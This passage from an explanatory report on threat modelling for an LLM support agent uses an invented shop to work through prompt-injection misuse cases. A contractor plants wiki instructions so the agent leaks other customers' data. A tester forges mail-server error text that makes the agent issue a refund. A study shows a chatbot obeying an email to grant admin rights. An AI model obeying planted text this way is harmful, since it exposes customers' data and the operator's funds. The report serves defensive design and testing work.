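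The contractor is the most debatable entry. He is an insider in Røstad's sense because he belongs to an authorised group. In a case study of a furniture retailer's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues rate the risk of injections in an internal knowledge base as low, because the company can presumably find out which employee was responsible, so there is far more accountability than with text from outside. They still consider screening worthwhile if the knowledge base is too large to check by hand.

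Their argument depends on whether anyone could trace the damage to the page. In this shop, the contractor leaves after three months, and the agent keeps no record of which pages it read. An investigator would see that an email containing customer data went out after a question about returns, and might well suspect the customer. Accountability will deter the contractor only if the shop builds a way to trace the damage to him, which is a reason to do the analysis before design. Schneider also recommends distinguishing levels of trust within internal sources, so that the agent answers sensitive questions only from pages that an authorised person has checked.

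The team has time to write only one misuse case in full. Røstad's formula, probability times consequence, isn't much help in choosing it, because nobody can estimate the probability for an agent that doesn't exist yet. Microsoft rejects multiplying the two for AI systems at a very large scale, where something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It prefers to set priorities by impact and use likelihood only to decide the form of the response. One shop operates at a much smaller scale, but ranking by impact is still useful here. A dishonest customer gets €40 at a time, while the contractor's text could take effect whenever the agent reads the page, whoever sent the email, so the team starts with the contractor.

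### Instructions in a wiki page

The misuse case follows Sindre and Opdahl's template. The short codes make it possible to refer to single entries later.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Obtain customer data through a wiki page |
| Summary | A contractor adds instructions to a wiki page. While answering an ordinary email, the agent follows them and sends other customers' details to an outside address. |
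| Author and date | Design team, before the tools are connected |
| Scope | The agent, the wiki and the support department |
| Abstraction and precision | The misuser's goal; first detailed version |
| Misuser profile | Insider on a three-month contract. Can edit every wiki page and knows which ones the support department uses. Needs no programming skills. Wants to sell the data. |
| Trigger | A customer asks about a subject that leads the agent to the page |
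| Preconditions | pc1: The agent's search includes pages that contractors can edit.<br>pc2: The agent can open any customer's record.<br>pc3: The agent can send email to any address.<br>pc4: The agent can still use both tools after reading a wiki page. |
| Assumptions | as1: Nobody notices the edit before the agent reads the page.<br>as2: The model acts on the planted text. |
| Basic path | 1. The contractor adds instructions to the page on returns.<br>2. A customer asks how to return a kettle.<br>3. The agent finds the page and reads it.<br>4. The agent opens other customers' records.<br>5. The agent sends their details to the contractor's private address.<br>6. The agent answers the question about the kettle, so the customer notices nothing. |
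| Alternative paths | ap1: An accomplice writes in as a customer, and the agent puts the details in its reply to him.<br>ap2: The agent sends nothing to the contractor but adds a link to a fraudulent website to its replies. |
| Technology and data variations | Visible text, text in the colour of the background, text in an attached file |
| Extension points | ep1: The contractor later restores the original page to hide the edit.<br>ep2: The contractor copies the text to other pages. |
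| Capture points | cp1: A colleague approves edits to pages that the agent reads (step 1).<br>cp2: The record tool refuses the request (step 4).<br>cp3: The email tool refuses the address (step 5).<br>cp4: A log connects the message with the page (afterwards). |
| Worst-case threat | The contractor receives customer data for months, and nobody finds out how. |
| Capture guarantee | No customer's details reach anyone except that customer and authorised staff. |
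| Related business rules | br1: All employees and contractors may edit the wiki.<br>br2: The agent may open any record, so that it can help customers who write from a new address. |
| Stakeholders and threats | Customers lose privacy and may become targets of fraud. The shop loses trust and may have to pay compensation. Support staff may come under suspicion. |

Most of these entries describe ordinary decisions about the agent rather than the attack. Each business rule is sensible on its own, but together they let someone who can edit a page about kettles reach every customer's record. Sindre and Opdahl include the field for business rules partly because filling it in may show an analyst that a rule is too weak.

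### From the misuse case to the design

Sindre and Opdahl treat what must not happen as a requirement and leave how to prevent it to design. The capture guarantee is therefore the requirement. The more specific design rules follow from the preconditions, since making any one of them false stops the basic path.

The team begins with pc3, the freedom to send email to any address. Recipients have to be limited once the agent has read text from outside, and every run of this agent starts with an email from outside, so the limit has to apply from the beginning. The shop's software, rather than the model, therefore chooses the recipient and allows only the address on file for the customer whose case is open and a few internal addresses for cases that need a colleague. This also means that someone who forges a customer's sender address won't receive the reply, because it goes to the real customer.

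This rule blocks the basic path but not ap1, since the contractor's accomplice is a customer and his address is on file. The team therefore has to address pc2 too. The software matches the incoming email to an account and opens only that record, and the record tool gives the model no way to enter a different customer number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a similar restriction for the furniture retailer's chatbot, which could be denied access to other users' data for the whole session.

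This conflicts with br2, because the agent can no longer look up customers who write from a new address. When a use case has the same preconditions as a misuse case, Sindre and Opdahl recommend asking whether the use case is strictly necessary. In this shop it isn't, because the agent can pass such emails to an employee, who asks the customer for an order number. The shop loses a small convenience, but the agent no longer needs access to every record.

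Neither rule prevents ap2, the false link. The recipient is the right customer and the message contains nobody else's data, but the contractor has still influenced the text. The team could allow only links to the shop's own website, or choose a different structure for the agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues derive several such structures from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger actions with harmful side effects. Three of their designs illustrate what the shop would have to give up.

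In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent decides on a fixed list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of an email assistant, the instruction comes from the mailbox's owner, whom the designers can trust. The support agent has no trusted person to instruct it, so it would have to make its plan from the customer's email. The pattern would therefore stop the contractor from adding a tool call, but it would not protect the shop from a dishonest customer. The contractor could still change the wording of a reply already in the plan.

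The dual LLM pattern uses two models. The first can call tools but never sees untrusted text. The second reads that text but has no tools, and returns its results under a label, such as "draft reply", that the first can pass on without seeing the contents. The contractor's text then can't cause a tool call. But the second model still writes the reply, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could tamper with that reply.

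The action-selector pattern is the strictest of the three: the model only chooses from a list of prepared actions and never sees their results. The shop's agent would send a standard text about returns. Instructions planted in the wiki would have no effect because the model would not read the wiki, but the agent would do little more than choose which standard letter to send.

The shop could instead ask an employee to approve every message. That would stop many attacks, including ap2 if the employee checks the links. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions and that even an attentive one may miss data hidden in non-printing characters. At 500 emails a day, reviewing would also take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

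The team limits refunds in ordinary software, as OpenAI suggests. The €40 limit applies to each refund, so 500 emails a day could in the worst case cost 500 × €40 = €20,000. An additional limit of €1,000 a day on all the agent's refunds reduces the worst case to €1,000 a day, whatever the model does. If a dishonest customer uses up the budget, honest customers may have to wait until the next day. A limit per customer would make this less likely.

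Under the last rule, the agent reads only wiki pages with a named owner, who approves changes, and the software logs which page versions were in the model's context when it sent a message. This makes as1 less likely to hold and provides the accountability that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume. It also limits ep1, since restoring the old page no longer hides what the agent read.

All of these changes take little work at this stage. The record tool doesn't exist yet, so restricting it means leaving one input out of a specification. If the shop found the same problem half a year after launch, it would have to change the tool, rewrite the agent's instructions, withdraw a service that customers had come to expect and repeat its tests. Plan-then-execute and the dual LLM pattern are even harder to add later, because they change the order in which the software calls the model, or the number of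 models. Because this example is invented, it can only show where the extra work would come from, not how much the shop would save.

### From the misuse case to a test

Once a first version of the agent is running, the team can turn the misuse case into a test. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment for agents that use tools, offers a suitable format. Each test combines a user task, which the agent is supposed to carry out, with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. The environment's data contains placeholders for the attacker's text. Formal checks of the environment's state then determine whether the agent completed each task.

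The basic path provides most of these parts:

- **User task:** A customer asks how to return a kettle.
- **Attacker goal:** Another customer's details reach someone outside the company.
- **Channel:** The returns page in the wiki, with a placeholder in the middle of the genuine text.
- **Pass criterion:** After the run, no outgoing message contains the details of any customer other than the one who wrote in, and that customer has received the correct instructions for returning the kettle.

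A program can check the first half of the criterion if the test system contains invented customers whose names and addresses occur nowhere else. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends planting such identifiers and flagging every appearance in the wrong place. Fixed checks also avoid the need for a second language model to judge the result, a method that *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes as unreliable. The second half is necessary because an agent that never replied to anyone would always pass the first.

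The team also has to decide what counts as success for the attacker. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, uses two definitions. Strict success requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the correct details, so a transfer to the wrong account doesn't count. Relaxed success also includes attempts at the harmful action, even if the details are wrong or incomplete.

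For the shop, the difference between the strict and relaxed definitions matters as soon as the new rules are in place. Suppose the model follows the planted text and tries to open another record, but the tool has no input for it. No data has leaked and the attack has failed by the strict definition, but it has succeeded by the relaxed one, so the team learns that it is relying entirely on the restrictions in the tools. Zhou's rule for injection tests requires the system to respect its constraints and to ignore the injected instructions. A blocked attempt meets the first condition but arguably not the second. It makes sense for the team to record the result under both definitions, because someone may later loosen the restriction.

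An agent may also pass a test because it could not have done what the attacker wanted anyway, for instance if the email tool was not working that day. AgentDojo therefore also runs each injection task as a normal user request to check whether the agent can carry it out. For the wiki test, the team would do this in a copy of the system without the new restrictions. A pass is evidence about how the model responds to planted text only if the agent can complete the task when the user requests it.

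AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, which gives more than 900 combinations. Doing the same for the shop, with four use cases and one goal for each of the five misusers, would give 20 tests, not counting variations in channel or wording.

### From a test finding to a new misuse case

The 20 tests cover only what the team thought of. Zhou therefore adds an exploration stage, in which testers or automated attackers search for ways to make the system violate its constraints. Successful attacks go through triage. In the consolidation stage, the team turns selected attacks into reproducible cases and adds them to its regression suite, a fixed set of tests that it repeats after changes. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction by comparing evaluation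 to running existing software tests, and red-teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them.

Suppose a tester registers as a customer with an email address on her own mail server. She asks about a late delivery and configures the server to reject the reply. A mail server that rejects a message can include a free-text explanation, which the email tool passes to the model as an error message. The tester writes the explanation to look as if it came from the shop's accounts department, and the agent issues a refund.

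According to the list of misusers, only the email tool's supplier could write to the fourth channel. The tester has found that any customer can do so, for free and without breaking into anything.

Under Zhou's scheme, the team could turn this finding directly into a regression test, but that test would contain only one message in one channel. If the team writes a misuse case first, it has to name the precondition that a tool passes on free text from a party outside the shop. It can then check its other tools for the same condition. For example, the payment tool may return messages from the customer's bank, and the delivery service may pass on notes from drivers. The new requirement is that tools return a fixed status code and no free text. The team adds the misuse case "obtain a refund through a delivery error" to the collection, and the table gets a second name for the last row.

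The team then has to decide when to repeat the tests. Zhou suggests running the regression suite automatically after a switch to a new model or provider, a change to the prompt templates or search ranking, or a major update of the documents. Zhou also suggests full regression tests and red-teaming when a team changes what the feature is supposed to do. Adding a fifth tool to the support agent would be such a change, and it would also add four pairs to the table.

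None of these events includes the contractor's edit, which is a small change to a single page. The regression suite can test how the agent responds to planted text, but it won't reveal that someone planted text in the real wiki yesterday. Detecting such an edit still depends on the page owner and the log.

Zhou developed the framework for language-model features in regulated software, using a documentation assistant for a clinical research platform as the case study. The framework's taxonomy includes injected instructions, but its tests mostly concern what an assistant writes rather than what an agent does with tools. Zhou states that nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations or uses, and that it sets no thresholds. A team that uses it must therefore decide how many failed runs are too many.

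### Does the model obey?

The team has assumed throughout that the model acts on the planted text (as2), but can't settle this on paper. The text might have no effect, or it might work only on some runs. OpenAI reports that one attack on ChatGPT worked half the time in testing with a particular user request, but that most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. The shop can't predict from either statement what its own agent would do with its own wiki.

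The team also needs to run the test many times, because the same input can lead to different outputs. If the agent follows the planted text with probability p, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.05, the chance of 20 clean runs is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, and the team would need 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. At that rate, if 50 of the shop's 500 daily emails lead the agent to the returns page, it would follow the planted text two or three times a day on average.

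Even 59 clean runs would be evidence only about the wording the testers chose. A contractor who sees that his first version has no effect can edit the page again.

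## How many threats do people find this way, and what does it cost?

The shop's team described five misusers, but a tester then found a route to the refund tool that the team had missed. Nobody knows what else the team missed, because the shop is invented and has no independent list of threats to compare against. Researchers have drawn up such lists for conventional software. They give several teams the same system, record their hours and compare their reports with the threats that experts consider valid. These studies have covered systems such as a newspaper's publishing platform, a drone and a truck's control unit, but no LLM agents.

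### Ten student teams with a catalogue of threats

Scandariato and colleagues give the most detailed figures. Their before-and-after comparison of requirements was part of a three-year study of STRIDE with 57 master's students. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed the publishing system before it had any security controls. They attended three 2.5-hour lectures and received about 50 pages of documentation and STRIDE's catalogue of threat trees. They began the analysis in a four-hour lab session, finished it at home over about ten days and recorded their person-hours. About half of their grade depended on the course projects, so they had good reason to take the work seriously.

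| Average per team, conventional software | |
|---|---|
| Person-hours | 25.1 |
| Valid threats | 21.1 |
| Incorrect threats | 4.9 |
| Overlooked threats | 38.7 |
| Precision | 0.81 |
| Recall | 0.36 |
| Valid threats per hour, without writing them up | 1.8 |
| Valid threats per hour, including the write-up | 0.9 |

Writing up the threats as misuse cases took about as long as all the earlier work, from drawing the diagram to finding the threats. A valid threat therefore took 33 minutes to find, but more than an hour to find and write up in the template.

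Precision and recall depend on how the researchers built the reference list. Two of them, both security experts, went through the threat trees and decided which concrete threats at the ends of the branches could apply to the system. This gave 55 to 62 threats for each team. A reported threat was valid if it matched one of these, fitted the security assumptions and described a realistic attack. Teams needed only one example of each threat, so a team that described eavesdropping on one data flow did not have to repeat it for the others. The two experts judged the 260 reported threats separately and disagreed on fewer than 4 per cent. If teams had had to report every repeat, the list would have averaged 214 threats, and one analyst working at the teams' pace would have needed up to 7 working days for the smallest diagram and up to 26 for the largest.

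The teams had searched for threats with the same trees, so a recall of 0.36 means that the average team missed almost two thirds of a list it had in front of it. The figure doesn't measure how well teams find threats that are missing from the catalogue. Any such threat would have counted as incorrect because it had no matching branch.

Teams also varied widely around the average. One team found 53 of 55 threats, another found 8 of 60, and half of the teams found a quarter or less. The team that found the largest share had chosen a small part of the system, with only seven elements in its diagram. It also reported the most incorrect threats, 15.

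Teams that worked longer did not find more threats. Scandariato and colleagues have no firm explanation, but several of their observations may help explain it. The teams spent about half of their hours writing, so a team could work for a long time on careful documents without finding anything new. One example per threat was enough, so looking at more elements did not help unless the team also considered more branches of the trees. The number of branches seems to have overwhelmed the students. Denial of service alone had 20, and the teams overlooked almost three times as many threats in that category as they found. They also seem not to have noticed how much they had missed. They rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and the teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more. Those teams may have understood the task better, or it may have seemed harder because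 they did more of it. With only ten teams, the study could also have missed a moderate effect of time.

In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system to which they had added authentication and authorisation. Their diagrams were more detailed and more than three times as large. The average time per team rose almost threefold, to 73.75 hours, but recall was no better, at 0.31. Precision was 0.76. Excluding time spent on the write-up, the teams found 0.5 valid threats an hour, down from 1.8. The sample is too small to show that this drop was more than chance, and only one expert reviewed these reports.

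### Cards, personas and STRIDE on the same systems

The SEI trials that preceded the hybrid method had more than 250 participants, from novices to professionals. According to Mead, each team learned one method and applied it to either an aircraft maintenance app or a drone, then did the same with another method and the other system. The reference list contained the threat types that professionals had identified. The trials used a lightweight variant of STRIDE adopted from the Ford Motor Company, so the results do not directly apply to the full procedure that the students used on the newspaper.

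| Method | Teams | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Great variation between teams |
| Security Cards | 23 | The most threat types, with substantial variation between teams |
| Persona non grata | 17 | The narrowest range, with the most consistent results |

No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. Teams using some of the methods never found certain types at all.

Shevchenko and colleagues conclude from these trials that Security Cards can help identify almost all threat types but produce many false positives, while personas produce few false positives but detect only a certain subset of threats. The near-complete coverage of the cards is compatible with the finding that no method reached a majority if different teams found different threats. All the card teams together may cover nearly everything while any one of them reports less than half. A company usually has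 one team, so the lower figure is the relevant one. It could get closer to the higher figure by having two small groups work separately and merging their lists. The SEI later tried this on a larger scale with the personas of 108 students.

Mead notes that threats outside the experts' list "may be false positives or just unusual". Security Cards are meant to bring out unusual ideas, so judging the cards against a list of what professionals expected must undervalue them somewhat, though the extent is unknown.

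### Misuse cases and attack trees

Neither study shows how well misuse cases work for finding threats, because in the first the students used the template only to record threats, and in the second misuse cases were one part of the persona method. Opdahl and Sindre compared misuse cases directly with attack trees, which branch out from an attacker's goal. Scandariato and colleagues report that 63 students took part and that attack trees seemed to lead to more threats. The students did not prefer either technique, and nobody assessed whether the threats were correct or relevant.

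In *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014) repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplaces. The practitioners again tended to find more threats with attack trees, but with misuse cases they tended to find threats from earlier stages of development, a difference that the student experiments had not shown. Karpati and colleagues recommend using both techniques together.

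The count may be higher partly because attack trees list variants of a threat separately. An attack tree for a stolen password can have separate branches for guessing it, intercepting it and tricking the operator into revealing it. A misuse case would describe these as alternative paths in one description, and McDermott and Fox advise analysts to merge such variants. Before design, finding earlier-stage threats may also be more useful than finding more threats, because a team can still drop a feature at that point.

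Two extensions of misuse cases did not raise the number of threats found either. In a study with 75 students, Karpati and other colleagues found no significant difference in results between misuse cases and mal-activity diagrams, which model how an attacker deceives people within a business process. They also ran an experiment with 33 students on misuse case maps, which relate misuse cases to the system's architecture. The students found the maps harder to learn and identified about as many threats with them, but they identified significantly more countermeasures. This supports repeating the analysis once a team has sketched the architecture.

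There is also a little evidence on how misuse cases work in practice. *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases* (2005), a master's thesis, followed a software development team through workshops and interviews. The team found the method easy to learn and use, and the thesis concludes that the result was good for the time and resources spent. This is qualitative evidence from one team, and it is more useful for judging whether developers will accept the method than for judging which threats they will miss.

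### Starting from the risk

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, observed seven practitioners at a large vehicle manufacturer. The system was a mobile app with which a driver or technician can install new software on a truck's control unit. One team of three used STRIDE and looked for threats element by element, leaving priorities until the end. A team of four used eSTRIDE, which reverses the order:

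1. The analysts list the assets and rate how important the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each one is.
2. They trace only the assets with at least one high rating through the diagram, from source to destination.
3. On that path they skip the threat categories that don't affect a highly rated objective. If only the integrity of the software update has a high rating, for example, they leave out information disclosure and denial of service.

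Each team had three hours of training and up to six hours for the analysis.

| | STRIDE, 3 people | eSTRIDE, 4 people |
|---|---|---|
| Documented threats | 27 | 13 |
| Valid | 12 | 13 |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Valid and of high priority | 4 | 8 |
| Valid threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |

STRIDE was slightly faster by the usual measure. But the rates imply that the STRIDE team worked for about four hours and the eSTRIDE team for about five, so the STRIDE team found one high-priority threat an hour and the eSTRIDE team found 1.6. A manager who looked only at the last row would choose STRIDE, even though the STRIDE team missed half of the high-priority threats that the eSTRIDE team reported.

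The STRIDE team finished about an hour early, so the time limit does not explain these omissions. It had noted that it saw no problem in places where the eSTRIDE team found serious threats. Many of its entries also gave little detail, such as "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The eSTRIDE team worked out how someone could collect the same data, and in the recordings it discussed in more detail whether attacks were feasible. Its coverage was narrower as a result, and its report omitted six valid threats of medium or low priority that the STRIDE team found.

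Each method had only one team, so the difference may be due to the people. The eSTRIDE team had an extra member, a trainee, and may have been more motivated because it was trying something new. Some of the researchers had also developed eSTRIDE. In an extended version of the study, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues added a second company, whose participants considered themselves security novices, bringing the total to 15 practitioners. The two methods again produced about the same number of threats in a given time, but eSTRIDE produced twice as many high-priority threats. Security expertise had only a small effect.

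### The price of a threat in person-hours

In one variant of STRIDE, analysts examine each component separately, and in the other they examine pairs of components that interact. Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested both in a controlled experiment with 110 students. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated it with 45 students, nearly all working in pairs, on a home-monitoring system.

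Neither the original experiment nor its replication found a significant difference in precision or in valid threats per hour. A different variant was slightly ahead in each. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equally good, but the results varied too much to show that, from no valid threats in some teams to ten in others. The original experiment found a significant difference in recall, which the replication did not measure.

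The hourly rates from these studies aren't directly comparable because the studies count hours differently. Scandariato and colleagues count person-hours, so four students working for an hour add four hours to the total. The other three studies count the time a team spent on the task. The last column of the table divides the rates from those three studies by team size, assuming four people per team for the 2018 experiment, which had teams of three to five.

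| Study of conventional software | Method | Valid threats per hour, as published | Approximate rate per person-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, years 1 and 2 | STRIDE | 1.8, or 0.9 with the write-up | 1.8, or 0.9 with the write-up |
| Scandariato and colleagues, year 3 | STRIDE | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | STRIDE by component | 4.35 | 1.1 |
| | STRIDE by interaction | 3.27 | 0.8 |
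| Mbaka and Tuma | STRIDE by component | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| | STRIDE by interaction | 3.57 | 1.8 |
| Tuma and colleagues, first company | STRIDE | 3 | 1.0 |
| | eSTRIDE | 2.6 | 0.7 |

Most of the gap between the practitioners' three threats an hour and the students' 0.9 disappears when the rates are calculated per person. For a first budget, one valid threat per person-hour is a reasonable guess, though the actual rate could be half or double that. This excludes training and the time needed to prepare the documentation.

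### How far to trust these counts

Most of the participants were students, and the evidence on whether professionals would do better is mixed. In *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for cybersecurity requirements*, Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues compared graduate students with security experts. Both drew bow-tie diagrams of cheating in a digital exam. A bow-tie diagram shows the causes of an unwanted event on the left, its consequences on the right, and barriers in between. About 30 students, working in small groups, produced 13 diagrams in half an hour, while the experts took about an hour each. The journal version of the study reports that the students covered most of the experts' threats and found additional ones.

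The students had taken digital exams, whereas the experts had little practical experience with them. The students' knowledge of the system seems to have made up for their lack of security training. But the comparison pools all 13 student diagrams, and even the most common threat, a cheat sheet on paper, appeared in only six of them. A single group of students would therefore have been a poor substitute for an expert.

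Comparisons between methods have been somewhat more consistent than absolute figures. Both students and practitioners found more threats with attack trees, and eSTRIDE led on high-priority threats at both an experienced company and an inexperienced one. But Mbaka and Tuma mention an experiment in which a visual risk assessment method beat a textual one at finding threats, while in a repetition the two were equivalent in the quality of the threats.

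The reference lists are a more serious weakness. They come from a catalogue, from professionals' expectations or from the researchers' own analysis. None of them records attacks carried out on the system. Recall therefore measures agreement with experts, who may miss the same threats.

Precision depends just as much on the judges' rules. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as incorrect if the students had left out its description or the assumption behind it, which gave one team 63 false positives. Average precision in their study was 0.40 for one variant and 0.43 for the other, compared with 0.62 and 0.58 in the original. Tuma and colleagues left vague threats out of the calculation, so the STRIDE team at the vehicle manufacturer had a precision of 1. If its 15 vague threats had counted as incorrect, its precision would have been 12 out of 27, or 0.44, about the same as for the student pairs.

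Incentives may also affect precision. In the replication, students passed by taking part, and the number of threats they listed did not affect their grade, because Mbaka and Tuma expected them to pad their lists if the count mattered. A company that judges a workshop by the number of threats it produces gives participants the same incentive to pad theirs.

### The case for an hour's work

Shostack (2022), in *Fast, Cheap, Good*, questions whether thoroughness is the right standard, because many organisations do no security work at all and their realistic alternative to a quick method is to do nothing. His three examples are Semgrep, a program that checks code automatically, and two games for finding threats, Elevation of Privilege and Security Fictions. Elevation of Privilege is a card game he devised, with a suit for each STRIDE category and a hint on every card. A game takes about an hour,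 including 5 to 15 minutes to draw a diagram of the system. In Security Fictions, one person plays an enemy of the system, and an engineer plays an insider who helps plan the attack. A session takes 15 minutes to an hour once somebody has prepared the scenarios.

Shostack's argument rests on what he calls light flaws, which people can find with little knowledge of security, the system, or both. In one study, an interface designer worked out how to impersonate another user using misleading characters. If light flaws are common, the first hour of analysis is worth far more than the twentieth, and developers can find these flaws themselves and leave the difficult ones to experts. Shostack assumes that they are common but has not measured it, and he admits that flaws could instead be spread evenly, in which case the first hour would find no more than any later hour.

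The student teams that worked longer did not find more threats. This is compatible with his view but does not confirm it, because no team stopped after an hour and so there is no early result to compare. The evidence for the games themselves is a small exploratory study and anecdotes. Scandariato and colleagues describe a similar gap in the evidence for an in-house alternative to STRIDE that replaces the element-by-element search with a library of 35 patterns. Its developer, Dhillon, says it was as effective as STRIDE and faster in 30 industrial projects, but supplies no data.

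Shostack also doubts that precision and recall capture quality. He suggests that a threat could instead count as good if the organisation cares enough to fix it, though he concedes there may be other reasons to leave a serious problem alone. By that standard, a bank and a falafel shop would rightly judge the same method differently. This is a fair point about priorities, and eSTRIDE's results support it, but it is less convincing as a reason to stop measuring recall, since a team can't decide whether to fix a threat it has overlooked.

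A team could combine the two approaches by spending an hour on a card game, then using the more expensive approach on the parts of the system that prompted the most worrying ideas. None of these studies has tested that combination.

### Which findings are likely to hold for agents?

A single team reports less than half of the reference list, different teams report different threats, and participants overestimate how complete their work is. These results have more to do with the people than with the system they analyse, so there is no obvious reason to expect better ones when the system contains a language model. It is therefore sensible to have a second group analyse the agent independently.

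Writing misuse cases should also take about as long for an agent, because the template is the same. At 0.9 valid threats an hour, the shop would need almost seven person-hours for six misuse cases, unless a language model did part of the writing. The work will also grow with the number of tools and channels, just as it grows with the number of elements in a data flow diagram. These studies measured the effort of a first analysis but not the effort of keeping it up to date, which may be greater for an agent whose model, prompts and tools change every few months.

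Starting from the most important assets also looks promising, because analysts then follow each asset from source to destination, much as the shop's team followed text from a channel to a tool. But it would be dangerous to use eSTRIDE's shortcut of skipping threats to a connection that analysts assume is secure, for example because it is encrypted and both ends have proved their identity. The shop's connection to its wiki could meet both conditions and still deliver the contractor's instructions to the agent.

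The recall and precision figures have not been tested on agents, and there are specific reasons not to transfer them. The students' threat trees came from a book published in 2006, long before anyone described indirect prompt injection. A team could find an example for every branch and never consider that an agent might follow instructions in a stranger's email. For precision, experts had to judge from a description whether an attack was realistic. Specialists can often do that for conventional software, but for an agent the answer may depend on whether a particular model follows a particular instruction, which has to be tested.

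It is also unclear how the methods would rank for agents, because nobody in these studies tried Security Cards, personas, attack trees or misuse cases on one, although a later study at a small company tried methods adapted to AI. Nor is it clear whose knowledge would help most. The students who analysed digital exams did well because they knew how people cheat in them. The shop's support staff know how customers lie about deliveries, and a security expert knows how attackers move through a network, but both may have little idea how the model will respond to an error message from a stranger's mail server.

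## Which agent threats do the adapted methods cover?

The students' threat trees contained nothing about instructions hidden in a stranger's email. Several authors have since covered this threat by giving STRIDE's categories new meanings, dividing agents into layers or publishing lists of known risks, so an analyst no longer has to think of prompt injection unaided. But the contractor's attack on the shop depended on a particular combination of channel, tools and permissions. A general list can't contain that combination and doesn't identify who would want to exploit it.

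### STRIDE with new meanings

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps the six STRIDE categories but reinterprets each one for AI systems. The examples in the table come from this paper.

| Category | Meaning in STRIDE-AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating a model | A service promises free access to a well-known model and records its users' code |
| Tampering | Poisoning data or a model | Someone plants triggers in training data so that the model misclassifies certain inputs |
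| Repudiation | Losing track of where an output came from | Without logs, nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
| Information disclosure | Recovering training data from a model | Repeated queries to a medical model reconstruct patients' data |
| Denial of service | Exhausting computing resources | Inputs make the model use as much time and energy as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | Getting around the model's safety training | A user's prompt leads the model to produce prohibited content |

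Analysts diagram how data moves from intake to the model, mark the trust boundaries along the way and go through the six categories at each boundary. They then build attack trees and choose defences by risk score. The score is likelihood times impact, each rated from 1 to 5, and 20 or more counts as critical.

None of these steps requires the analyst to consider who would attack or why. On the likelihood scale, which does reflect attackers' means, an attack scores 1 if it requires substantial resources and no public tools exist for it, and 5 if automated tools put it within a beginner's reach. The contractor's attack would score high because he only needs to write a few sentences. But the analyst would first have to find out that contractors can edit the wiki, and nothing in the procedure prompts the analyst to check.

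The new meanings also concern the model more than the agent around it. If the support agent sends one customer's address to another, it discloses information in the original sense, though nobody has recovered any training data. A fraudster who forges a customer's sender address is spoofing without impersonating a model. Analysts should therefore keep the old meanings alongside the new ones. *ASTRIDE* (2025) does this more explicitly by adding a category to STRIDE for attacks specific to agents.

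Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their framework on a chatbot in a test environment. The chatbot used a small open model, Llama-3-8b, to answer questions about a fictional company's products, and it took customers' emails into its context. They identified the emails as a critical entry point and indirect prompt injection as a likely threat. They then wrote 50 attack prompts of five types and ran each three times. The attack success rate fell from 80 to 15 per cent after they stripped markup from retrieved documents and put delimiters around the emails. They don't say whether the rate counts prompts or runs. Either way, the figures for the separate types must be rounded, since one of them, 85 per cent, would be 8.5 of 10 prompts or 25.5 of 30 runs.

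This is better evidence for the two defences than for STRIDE-AI. No other team analysed the chatbot without STRIDE-AI for comparison, and Greshake and colleagues had described indirect injection three years earlier. The reviewers also judged only the chatbot's text. In one published reply, the model says it has made an angry customer an administrator and prints a list of users with passwords. The description of the chatbot mentions no tool that could do either, so the reply shows that the model complied with the email, but not that anyone gained access to anything.

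### Seven layers

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) describes MAESTRO, a framework published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. MAESTRO divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the "agent ecosystem" in which agents interact with users and other software. Each layer has its own list of threats, with about 50 threats across all seven.

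The analysts assign the system's components to the layers and go through the lists. They then look for threats that cross layers, assess likelihood and impact, plan defences, put them in place and keep monitoring. In Huang's example of a cross-layer threat, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure that runs an agent, plants false data in the agent's data store and so corrupts the next version of the model.

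In the shop, the wiki would belong to the data operations layer, whose listed threats include malicious data in the software that retrieves documents. The email tool would belong to the agent ecosystem layer, whose listed threats include tool misuse. The contractor's attack would therefore appear as a separate entry in each layer, and the analysts would have to connect the two in the third step. Huang tells them to examine how the layers interact and names typical patterns, such as data leaking from one layer through another, but gives no procedure for working through the possible connections. Prompt injection appears only in a later set of examples, where an attacker writes malicious prompts to a conversational agent.

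Huang praises an older method, PASTA, for encouraging analysts to think about attackers' motivation, but MAESTRO's six steps don't include this. The threat lists assume various kinds of attackers, and only some entries mention what the attackers want, such as computing power for mining cryptocurrency.

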